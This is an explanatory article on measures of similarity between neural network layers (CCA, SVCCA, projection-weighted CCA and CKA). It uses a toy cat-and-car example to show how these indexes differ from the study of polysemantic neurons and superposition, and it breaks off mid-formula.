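# Measures of similarity between neural network layers, and why they do not score individual neurons

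## What is being compared: layers, neurons and their activations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for every input. A similarity index is a formula that takes the activations of two layers on the same inputs and returns one number for how similar the layers are. The layers can belong to the same network or to two networks, which may differ in size, training data or random starting weights. The two best-known indexes are singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SVCCA*, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

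Researchers use similarity measures to follow how a layer changes during training, to study how extra width or depth affects a network, or to check how closely a small network matches the larger one it is meant to imitate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists these uses and many more. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying question, whether two systems represent the same thing in the same way, to John Locke, who considered whether two people might see the same colour differently. Neuroscientists now ask it about human and monkey brains, or about a brain and a computer model, usually by presenting the same stimuli to both.

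Another line of research examines what individual neurons respond to. Some respond to a single recognisable thing, others to several unrelated things. A layer similarity index does not show this, though it can be mistaken for doing so because both lines of research start from the same recorded activations.

### The activation matrix

Suppose a layer has p neurons and a researcher runs n inputs through the network. The activation matrix X contains the layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A row gives the position of one input in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A column gives one neuron's responses to all n inputs.

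For example, suppose network A has a layer with two neurons. One outputs 1 if an image contains a cat and 0 if not, and the other does the same for cars. The network is given four images, which contain neither, only a cat, only a car, and both, in that order. The rows of the layer's activation matrix are the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the corners of a square. The columns are the cat neuron's responses, (0, 1, 0, 1), and the car neuron's, (0, 0, 1, 1).

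Raghu and colleagues built their method on the columns. A complete description of a neuron would list its output for every possible input, which is impossible in practice, so they represent each neuron as a vector of its outputs on a finite dataset of n inputs. They represent a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span, meaning every vector that one can produce by adding multiples of them. A subspace has no preferred axes, so two layers with quite different neurons can span the same subspace.

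*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of single neurons in language models, uses "neuron" only for activations that come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Papers on layer similarity use the word more loosely, for any coordinate of a layer. The looser sense is adequate for comparing layers, but the stricter one matters when interpreting a single neuron.

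A convolutional layer applies the same detectors at every position of an image, so its activations can be arranged into rows and columns in more than one way. A layer of height h, width w and c channels produces h × w × c numbers per image. Raghu and colleagues describe two layouts. If the comparison is between two versions of the same layer, each image position can count as a separate input, which gives c columns and h × w rows per image. If the layers differ, their positions do not correspond, and each of the h × w × c numbers is treated as a separate neuron. The choice changes n and p by orders of magnitude, so any reported score should be accompanied by the layout used.

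Most indexes also assume centered columns, meaning that each column has had its mean subtracted so that every neuron averages zero over the dataset. In network A both means are 0.5, so the columns become (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) for cat and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for car. The square keeps its size and shape, but its center moves to the origin. Klabunde and colleagues point out that such a shift preserves the distances between inputs but changes their angles as seen from the origin. Here the cat image and the car image are at a right angle before centering and in opposite directions after it. Choosing to center therefore means ignoring each neuron's average activity. From here on, X denotes the centered matrix of one layer and Y that of a second layer.

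The Gram matrix, XX^T, holds the inner product of every pair of rows, which is calculated by multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding up the results. It shows which inputs the layer places near each other. For network A, every image has an inner product of 0.5 with itself, 0 with the images at the two neighbouring corners of the square and −0.5 with the image at the opposite corner. The Gram matrix has n rows and n columns however many neurons the layer has, so it can be used to compare a layer of 50 neurons with one of 5,000.

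### What may change without changing the score

Two networks trained from different random weights will almost never have identical activation matrices, even if they do the same job in the same way. One reason is that the order of the neurons is arbitrary. A similarity index therefore needs a rule for which differences to ignore, and researchers state these rules as transformations of X. With two neurons, one can draw each transformation using network A's square, with the cat neuron on the horizontal axis and the car neuron on the vertical.

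A permutation reorders the columns. Swapping the two neurons flips the picture about its diagonal.

An orthogonal transformation replaces X with XQ, where Q is a square matrix with Q^T Q = I. In the picture, it rotates the square about the origin or reflects it. It preserves all distances and angles between inputs, as well as the Gram matrix. Permutations are a special case.

Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. The square grows or shrinks, and its angles stay as they were.

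An invertible linear transformation replaces X with XM, where M is any matrix that has an inverse. It may mix the neurons and stretch some directions more than others, so the square can become a thin rectangle or a slanted parallelogram. Distances and angles generally change, but no information is lost, because multiplying by the inverse of M restores the square.

These classes are nested. Any invertible M is equivalent to an orthogonal transformation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another orthogonal transformation. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that if an index is unchanged by both orthogonal transformations and the rescaling of individual neurons, it is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation.

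An index s is invariant to a class of transformations if s(X, Y) = s(XM, YN) for every M and N in that class. M and N can differ, so applying a different transformation to each layer does not change the score. The index treats all the transformed versions of a layer as the same layer, though they may not be equivalent for other purposes.

Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favour invariance to all invertible linear transformations, because the next layer can absorb the inverse into its weights and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to the uneven stretching these transformations can cause, even if the finished network is not, so they ask only for invariance to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. Both groups treat rotation as harmless, and the common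 measures ignore it, but Klabunde and colleagues give a counterexample. In some word embeddings (tables that represent each word as a vector), every axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would mix those meanings together.

Two further networks, which see the same four images, show what is at stake. Network B is network A after an orthogonal transformation, a turn of 45 degrees with one axis flipped. Its neurons are (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2. Network C keeps the cat neuron and multiplies the car neuron by 0.1, which is an invertible linear transformation but not an orthogonal one. These are the centered activations:

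| Image | A: cat | A: car | B: (cat + car)/√2 | B: (cat − car)/√2 | C: cat | C: 0.1 × car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Cat only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Car only | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a car, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although it looks more like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network might represent but people have not discovered. They prefer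 the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element that would explain all three responses.

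A neuron counts as polysemantic only if the concepts it responds to are unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons faceted, because "cutlery" covers them all, and contrasts it with a polysemantic neuron that fires for dice and poetry. The paper acknowledges that this distinction is currently subjective. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add to their definition the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must also change the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts, which a table of activations cannot establish by itself.

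By any of these standards, the neurons of A and C are monosemantic and those of B are not. The activation of B's first neuron goes up for a cat and for a car. The activation of its second goes up for a cat and down for a car, and is 0 for both the image with neither and the image with both.

### Superposition, and why it is something else

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues used the term for a pattern they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues model each feature as a direction in activation space, and the activations as the sum of the directions of the features present. A layer with p neurons can have at most p directions at right angles to each other. If it stores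 more than p features, some of their directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of superposition with two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder (a function from activations back to features) must recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The paper's example of two features in one neuron fits the cats and cars. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 for a cat, −1 for a car and 0 for neither, and the decoder reads the positive part as "cat" and the negative part as "car". This works unless both appear together, in which case they cancel and the decoder reports neither. If each feature is present independently with probability p (not the number of neurons here), the decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each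 feature's variance. That is about 95% for features present 5% of the time, and zero in the four images above, where each is present half the time. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half in both cases. So whether a layer holds features in superposition depends on how rare the features are and which decoders are allowed, and neither can be seen by looking at the neuron.

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons, as in network B, which has two of each. Its cat direction is (1, 1)/√2 and its car direction is (1, −1)/√2. These are at right angles, so they do not overlap. Adding B's two neurons and dividing by √2 recovers the cat feature exactly, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 recovers the car feature. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to argue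 that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas overlap between feature directions does not. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studying one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but superposition is a property of a whole layer, and showing it conclusively requires finding more features than neurons.

Whether a real network is likely to turn its axes like this depends on the layer. Where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Other parts of a network have no such nonlinearity. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which all its layers add their output, and turned axes should be expected there.

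A privileged basis encourages a network to align features with individual neurons, but does not guarantee that it will. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and take the difference, which requires neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, much like those of network B. The post adds that one could just as well call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic. Its author still expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of polysemanticity in practice, and doubts that features rotated relative to the neurons explain the clearest cases in language models. That seems reasonable, though it is a judgement. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language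 models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone do not confirm.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of rotating a layer in a real network. They took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They compared each unit's activity with a large set of images labelled for visual concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours, and counted how many different concepts at least one unit picked out. When they applied a random rotation to the layer and counted again, the number had fallen by 80%. The rotation destroyed much of the match between concepts and single units, but the rotated layer could still do everything the original could, because a network that first rotates it back gives exactly the same outputs.

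### Two questions about the same numbers

Judging whether two layers are alike means comparing a pair of activation matrices, and the result depends on which transformations we choose to ignore. Counting how many things a neuron responds to involves a single column, but it also requires a list of features to check that column against, which no activation matrix contains. For example, both neurons in network B are polysemantic if the list contains "cat" and "car", but neither is if the list contains "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" instead.

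The three networks show that these are separate questions. All three span the same subspace, since each one's columns are combinations of the cat column and the car column, so they are the same layer under Raghu and colleagues' definition. The distance between every pair of images is also the same in A and B, but each of A's neurons responds to one feature while each of B's responds to two. Each of C's neurons responds to one feature, as in A, but the distances differ. Adding a car to an empty scene moves the image by 1 in network A and by only 0.1 in network C.

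## Comparing layers with canonical correlation: CCA, SVCCA and projection weighting

Networks A, B and C span the same subspace, so an index that compares subspaces should treat them as the same layer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the classical tool for comparing subspaces. Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936 to relate two sets of measurements. Neuroscientists used it to compare simulated brain activity with recordings before Raghu and colleagues applied it to the layers of deep networks.

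### How CCA works

CCA compares combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. Give each neuron in X a weight and add up the weighted columns. The result, Xw, is a new column with one number per input. Do the same for Y with weights v. CCA finds the weights that make Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible, and their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of columns, a third, and so on. Kornblith and colleagues write step i as

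ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ), subject to Xwᵢ ⊥ Xwⱼ and Yvᵢ ⊥ Yvⱼ for all j < i.

The constraints require each new column to be at right angles to the earlier ones from the same layer. Without them, every later step would find the first pair again. If the smaller layer has p₁ neurons, there are p₁ canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

The canonical correlations can be computed without searching for the weights. We replace X with Q_X, a matrix whose columns span the same subspace but have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and replace Y with Q_Y in the same way. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_X^T Q_Y, the factors by which this matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes. Replacing X with Q_X discards how strongly the layer varies in each direction, so CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation.

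Two summaries turn the list of correlations into one number:

- mean correlation: ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … ) / p₁
- mean squared correlation: R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … ) / p₁

Squaring shrinks weak correlations more than strong ones. If the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the mean square is 0.52. Weak correlations often arise by chance, and they inflate the mean square less than the mean. Raghu and colleagues used the plain mean. Several statistical packages report the sum of the squared correlations as Pillai's trace, and dividing it by p₁ gives the mean square.

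For network A, the cat and car columns have length 1 and are at right angles, so Q_A is just A. Likewise, Q_B is B. The matrix Q_A^T Q_B has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). It rotates and reflects the plane without stretching it, so both canonical correlations are 1. For network C, giving the car column length 1 means multiplying it by 10, which turns C back into A, so both canonical correlations between A and C are also 1. CCA therefore gives both pairs a score of 1, whichever summary one uses.

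Four images are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real comparison. Centered columns with four entries lie in a three-dimensional space, and any two planes through the origin in that space share a line. The first canonical correlation between two layers with two neurons each would therefore be 1 whatever the neurons responded to. The problem gets worse as layers get wider, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that CCA gives the same score to all layers whose columns span the whole space. A CCA score is only informative if the number of inputs is much larger than the number of directions compared.

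### SVCCA: dropping the faint directions first

CCA gives a direction that barely varies the same importance as one that dominates the layer. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 directions exactly, and the other 150 in each are unrelated noise. The mean correlation would be about 0.25, plus whatever the noise adds by chance, although the layers agree on everything that matters. Faint directions also make the calculation numerically unstable. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes them first:

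1. Center the columns of both activation matrices.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each matrix, X = USV^T. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the layer's subspace, and the diagonal of S lists their singular values, from largest to smallest. The square of a singular value is proportional to the variance along its direction.
3. In each layer, keep the top directions that together account for 99% of the variance.
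4. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
5. Average the canonical correlations.

Network C shows the effect of the third step. Its singular values are 1 for the cat neuron and 0.1 for the car neuron, and their squares are 1 and 0.01. The cat neuron accounts for 1/1.01 of the variance, or 99.01%, which just passes the threshold, so SVCCA drops the car neuron. Network A has two equal singular values and keeps both directions. CCA then compares two directions from A with one from C, so it finds a single canonical correlation, which is 1 because A contains an exact copy of the cat column.

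The SVCCA score now depends on the divisor. Raghu and colleagues define it as the size of the smaller layer, here 2, which gives a score of 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the smaller number of directions kept, here 1, which gives a score of 1. Recent papers do the same, including *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) and *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The gap can be larger in real layers. If two layers of 512 neurons each keep 100 directions and these match perfectly, the score is about 0.2 with the first divisor and 1 with the second.

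There is a second ambiguity in the original paper. Its main text asks for 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values themselves, not their squares. By that formula, the cat neuron accounts for only 1/1.1 of the total, or 91%, so the car neuron stays. The appendix formula never keeps fewer directions than the variance rule and often keeps more. For A compared with C, the possible scores are:

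| Rule for keeping directions | Directions kept in C | Score, dividing by directions kept | Score, dividing by layer size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of squared singular values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% of summed singular values | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who reports an SVCCA score should therefore state the rule, the divisor and the number of directions kept in each layer. The number of directions matters even when everyone agrees on the formula. Raghu and colleagues describe a 50-dimensional layer that matches 50 directions in each of two 200-dimensional layers. The other 150 directions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other. The average correlation is 1 in both comparisons, so only the number of directions kept, about 50 in the layer with noise and 200 in the other, distinguishes them.

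SVCCA also loses CCA's invariance because it truncates. For example, a mirror image of network C would keep the car neuron at full strength and multiply the cat neuron by 0.1. CCA gives the two networks a score of 1, since each is a rescaled version of the other. SVCCA with the variance rule keeps only the cat direction in network C and only the car direction in its mirror image. These directions are uncorrelated, so the score is 0. If the factor were 0.11 in both networks, SVCCA would keep both directions in each, and the score would be 1.

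Such a large jump is unlikely in a wide layer, where a few directions near the threshold make up a small part of the average. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a test that rescaled single neurons, some by factors as small as 0.00003, left SVCCA between 0.97 and 0.99. But a low-variance direction is not necessarily noise, because the next layer can amplify it.

### What Raghu and colleagues found with it

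Raghu and colleagues first used SVCCA to estimate how many directions a layer needs. They trained two copies of a convolutional network from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran SVCCA on corresponding layers. They then projected a layer's output onto the top k directions that SVCCA had found and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. In a layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for their high activations, they needed far more than 25 to reach the same accuracy. The result is less surprising with ten classes than it would be with thousands, but it shows that a layer can use far fewer dimensions than it has neurons.

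A follow-up experiment tested whether these directions lined up with individual neurons. After projecting the layer onto its top 20 directions, the researchers projected it again onto the neurons that contributed most to them. Even 100 neurons did not preserve the accuracy of the 20 directions, so each direction must draw on more than five neurons on average. This is evidence that the useful directions are spread over many neurons, but it does not show how many features any one neuron responds to. SVCCA treats directions that line up with neurons the same as any others.

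The best-known finding comes from Raghu and colleagues, who saved a convolutional network and a residual network (one in which connections skip over layers) at many points during training on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer at each point with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones. They also report this order for a recurrent network trained on text.

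The researchers suggested a way to train with less computation, called Freeze Training. Each layer stops updating at a point in training that matches its position in the network, so in a ten-layer network the first layer stops after 10% of the training time and the fifth after 50%. Once a layer is frozen, its updates no longer have to be computed. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images also appeared to improve. They compared this effect to early stopping, which means ending training before a network starts to overfit.

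They also used the shared directions to compress a network, shrinking each of its last five layers to 35% of its original size with little loss of accuracy. They then compared the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with its output for single classes. The correlation with "fire truck" rose at earlier layers than the correlation with dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had almost identical correlations at each layer.

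### Convolutional layers

Whether SVCCA is practical for a convolutional layer depends on how the activation matrix is laid out. Comparing two versions of the same layer requires only one column per channel, but comparing different layers requires one for every combination of channel and position. In the second case, a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 columns, and its covariance matrix has more than four billion entries.

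Raghu and colleagues found a shortcut that applies a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, rewriting its grid of activations as a sum of wave patterns. The transform is a kind of rotation, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. Patterns of different frequencies are uncorrelated if the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image and the layers wrap around at the edges of the image. The covariance matrix then splits into 1,024 separate blocks of 64 by 64, with about four million entries in all. Ordinary photographs meet the first condition only roughly, but in a network trained on ImageNet, the researchers found that the split held approximately even without the shifted copies.

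Averaging each channel over all positions is even simpler. It gives one row per image and one column per channel, but discards information about where in the image each channel responded.

### Projection weighting

The 99% rule either keeps a direction or drops it. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) proposed weighting the directions instead. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled soon became uncorrelated with their earlier values. The researchers interpreted the stable directions as signal and the others as noise, and concluded that a plain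 mean of the correlations would underestimate how similar two layers are.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean with

ρ_PW = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical column of X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of neuron j. The angle brackets denote an inner product. A direction gets a large weight if many neurons in X, or a few strongly active ones, have a component along it.

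To test this, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions in each pair carried a shared signal, which they rotated in one of the layers, and the rest held separate, weaker noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean also fell, PWCCA stayed nearly constant, and SVCCA came in between. The test favors PWCCA because the researchers made the noise weaker than the signal. They justify this by noting that removing small weights from a network usually does not harm it.

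The weights depend only on the neurons of X, so swapping the two layers can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, because the weights depend on which axes the neurons lie along. Suppose that, on the same four images, layer X has neurons that respond to "cat plus car" and to "car", and layer Y has neurons that respond to "cat" and to "both or neither". The canonical correlation is 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the car direction. In X, the cat direction has a weight of 1 and the car direction a weight of 2, so PWCCA is 1/3. Taking the weights from Y instead gives 1/2. Rotating X by 45 degrees makes its neurons (cat + 2 × car)/√2 and cat/√2. Both directions then have a weight of √2, and the score rises to 1/2, although the distances between the images have not changed.

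Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in the formula removes this dependence. The result then equals the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. In the example, that share is 1/3 both before and after the rotation.

PWCCA is not generally invariant to rescaling single neurons. Networks A and C differ only in the scale of one neuron, but compared with the layer Y above, A scores 0.5 and C scores 0.91. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* describes PWCCA as exactly invariant to such rescaling. This holds when a layer is compared with a rescaled copy of itself, because every canonical correlation is then 1 and so is any weighted average of them. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as lacking invariance even to rotation.

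PWCCA is sensitive to the neuron axes, but it does not describe single neurons. It adds up the contributions of all neurons before it weights the correlations, and it returns one number for the pair of layers. For networks A and B that number is 1, although each neuron in A responds to one feature and each neuron in B responds to two.

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and networks trained on a fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorise. Early layers were about equally similar across all the networks. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were clearly more alike, while two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on correct labels. In another experiment, wider networks were more similar to each other than narrow ones were, and networks separated by smaller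 distances tended to be more accurate on new images (correlation −0.96). The researchers suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without a validation set. This needs more evidence, because the networks differed in width, which could have affected both distance and accuracy.

They also confirmed on recurrent language networks that layers nearer the input settle first. The pattern changed noticeably when they used the plain mean, so such conclusions can depend on the averaging method.

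### Where researchers still use SVCCA

Papers from 2026 often use SVCCA as a baseline or include it alongside CKA. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a method that learns to predict how similar two layers are. *The Geometry of Updates* uses it as a baseline for an alignment measure that is based on Fisher information and depends on more than the activations. The paper proves that two cases can have an SVCCA of 1 and an alignment of 0 in the output layer.

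Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, compared the layers of a small vision transformer over 100 rounds of training, using 1,000 validation images. The layers became less similar by both SVCCA and CKA, quickly at first and then more slowly. At the end, neighbouring layers were still highly similar, with the clearest break between the fourth and the fifth.

Huang and colleagues adapted the method to compare attention heads, the units of a transformer that move information between words. They connect the most similar 25% of pairs to form a graph. In six language models, and at seven stages in the training of another, graphs with more tightly knit clusters and short paths were associated with better performance on reasoning problems. To score each pair, they apply a function that emphasises canonical correlations near 1 and add up the results, instead of averaging the correlations. A correlation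 of 0.99 counts almost five times as much as one of 0.5, and pairs that keep more directions can reach higher totals. They chose canonical correlation because brain researchers build similar graphs from correlations, and do not argue that it is better than CKA in general.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compares how a vision-language model represents words when it is given a blank image, noise, a matching photograph or no image. It first rescales every neuron to the same variance, then keeps the top 10 directions of each matrix instead of enough directions to reach a set percentage of the variance. In network C, that rescaling would restore the car neuron to full strength before truncation. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) applies the formula to weights instead of activations. It compares two linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, one for the correct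 count of objects and one for the model's answer, to see whether they use the same subspace.

The choice between SVCCA and CKA can affect a study's conclusion. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) examined machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. It compared unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained from scratch without the data. Both indexes showed similar patterns across layers, but in the last two layers, the SVCCA score between separately retrained classifiers was lower than their CKA score. This lowered the standard for the unlearned models, so they looked closer to successful forgetting under SVCCA. Yong and colleagues based their main results on CKA, which they think has largely replaced SVCCA for networks trained from different random weights. They cite Kornblith and colleagues, who found that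 CKA could match corresponding layers of such networks where SVCCA usually failed.

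## Comparing layers with centered kernel alignment

CCA needs many more inputs than neurons. The convolutional layer described above has 65,536 columns, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues showed that every index with CCA's invariance has this problem. To avoid it, they proposed CKA, which gives up part of that invariance.

### Why full linear invariance fails for wide layers

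Their Theorem 1 concerns two layers X and Y, each with n inputs and p neurons. Both activation matrices have rank n, so their columns span the whole n-dimensional space, which requires p ≥ n. If an index s does not change when its first argument is multiplied by any invertible matrix, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third layer Z.

The proof constructs an invertible matrix M that turns X into Y. Adding p − n rows to X, orthogonal to its existing rows, gives a square, invertible matrix X′. Y is extended to Y′ in the same way. If M = X′⁻¹Y′, then X′M = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XM = Y. Since Y is an invertible linear transformation of X, the index must give both the same score.

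For example, suppose one table holds the activations of a trained layer of 4,096 neurons on 1,000 images, and a second table of the same size holds random numbers. If both tables have rank 1,000, every index that is invariant to every invertible linear transformation gives them the same score against any third layer. Centering lowers both ranks to 999, but the scores still match because the columns of the two tables still span the same space. More inputs would help, but some networks have more neurons in a layer than there were examples in the training set. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural to need more data to compare two networks than to train them.

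### The case for ignoring rotation but not stretching

The second argument, mentioned earlier, is that uneven stretching affects training. Even in a linear model, gradient descent makes the fastest progress along the input directions with the most variance. If training stops early, or the model has more parameters than it needs, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. But rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training outcomes if the initial weights favour no direction, as is the case for independent Gaussian weights.

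Scale also appears to be consistent between networks. Kornblith and colleagues took the same layer from two networks with different random starting weights and plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along its top two principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. The plots looked similar. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these high-variance directions, and methods such as style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, use such distances successfully. An index with full linear invariance cannot distinguish networks that match only in their high-variance directions from networks that match only in their low-variance ones.

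These are good reasons to take scale into account, but they do not show that faint directions don't matter to the finished network. One way to think about the choice is to consider how much of one representation a limited family of predictors can recover from another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines similarity this way and finds that CKA behaves like an estimate of it. An index's invariances then indicate which predictors it assumes. Networks A and C differ for a predictor that can only rotate activations, but are equivalent for one that can also rescale each neuron.

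### From inner products to linear CKA

CKA compares the layers' Gram matrices, XX^T and YY^T. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives a large total when both layers place the same inputs near each other. The calculation rests on an identity:

Σᵢⱼ (XX^T)ᵢⱼ (YY^T)ᵢⱼ = tr(XX^T YY^T) = ‖Y^T X‖²_F

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of its squared entries. The second equality holds because moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so tr(XX^T YY^T) = tr(Y^T XX^T Y). The left side compares the layers one pair of inputs at a time. The right side takes the inner product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y and adds up the squares. One can split this sum into a share for each neuron, but a different choice of axes changes the shares without changing the total.

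Dividing the total by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) for linear similarity. It equals the sum of the squared covariances between the neurons of one layer and those of the other. Statisticians introduced HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general form accepts any two tables K and L of similarities between inputs, as long as a valid kernel (a function that acts as an inner product, possibly in a larger space) produced them:

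HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², where H = I − 11^T/n

The matrix H does the centering, and 1 stands for a column of ones.

HSIC depends on the overall size of the activations. If one layer's activations double, its linear HSIC with any other layer quadruples. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the HSIC of each layer with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. For centered X and Y and linear similarity, the result is

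CKA = ‖Y^T X‖²_F / (‖X^T X‖_F ‖Y^T Y‖_F).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, treated as vectors. It is 0 only if no neuron in X has any linear correlation with any neuron in Y, and 1 only if the Gram matrices are proportional. In that case, a rotation or reflection and a uniform change of scale turn one layer into the other, apart from unused dimensions. Statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient and as Tucker's congruence coefficient.

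For networks A and B, all four entries of B^T A are 0.71 or −0.71, and their squares add up to 2. Each network's columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so A^T A and B^T B are both the identity matrix, each with Frobenius norm √2. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2) = 1.

For networks A and C, C^T A has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. C^T C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so the denominator is √2 × √1.0001 = 1.4143. CKA is therefore 1.01/1.4143 = 0.714, although the CCA score for the same pair is 1. CKA is below 1 because the networks' Gram matrices differ. The inner product of the empty image and the car image is 0 in network A. In network C it is 0.2475, almost as large as the empty image's inner product with itself, 0.2525. The two images nearly coincide in C because the car neuron is so weak.

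Linear CKA requires no matrix decomposition. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 512 neurons, computing the three 512 by 512 products in the formula takes less computation than computing two 10,000 by 10,000 Gram matrices. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the Gram matrices are smaller. Linear CKA can still distinguish layers in that case, unlike CCA, but the standard estimate is biased upwards when there are few inputs, so it needs a correction or a baseline.

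### High-variance directions dominate

Singular value decompositions of the two layers show how CKA and CCA differ. Let uᵢ be the i-th column of U in the decomposition X = USV^T, and let λᵢ be the square of its singular value, which reflects the variance along that direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. The mean squared canonical correlation is

R² = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁,

while linear CKA is

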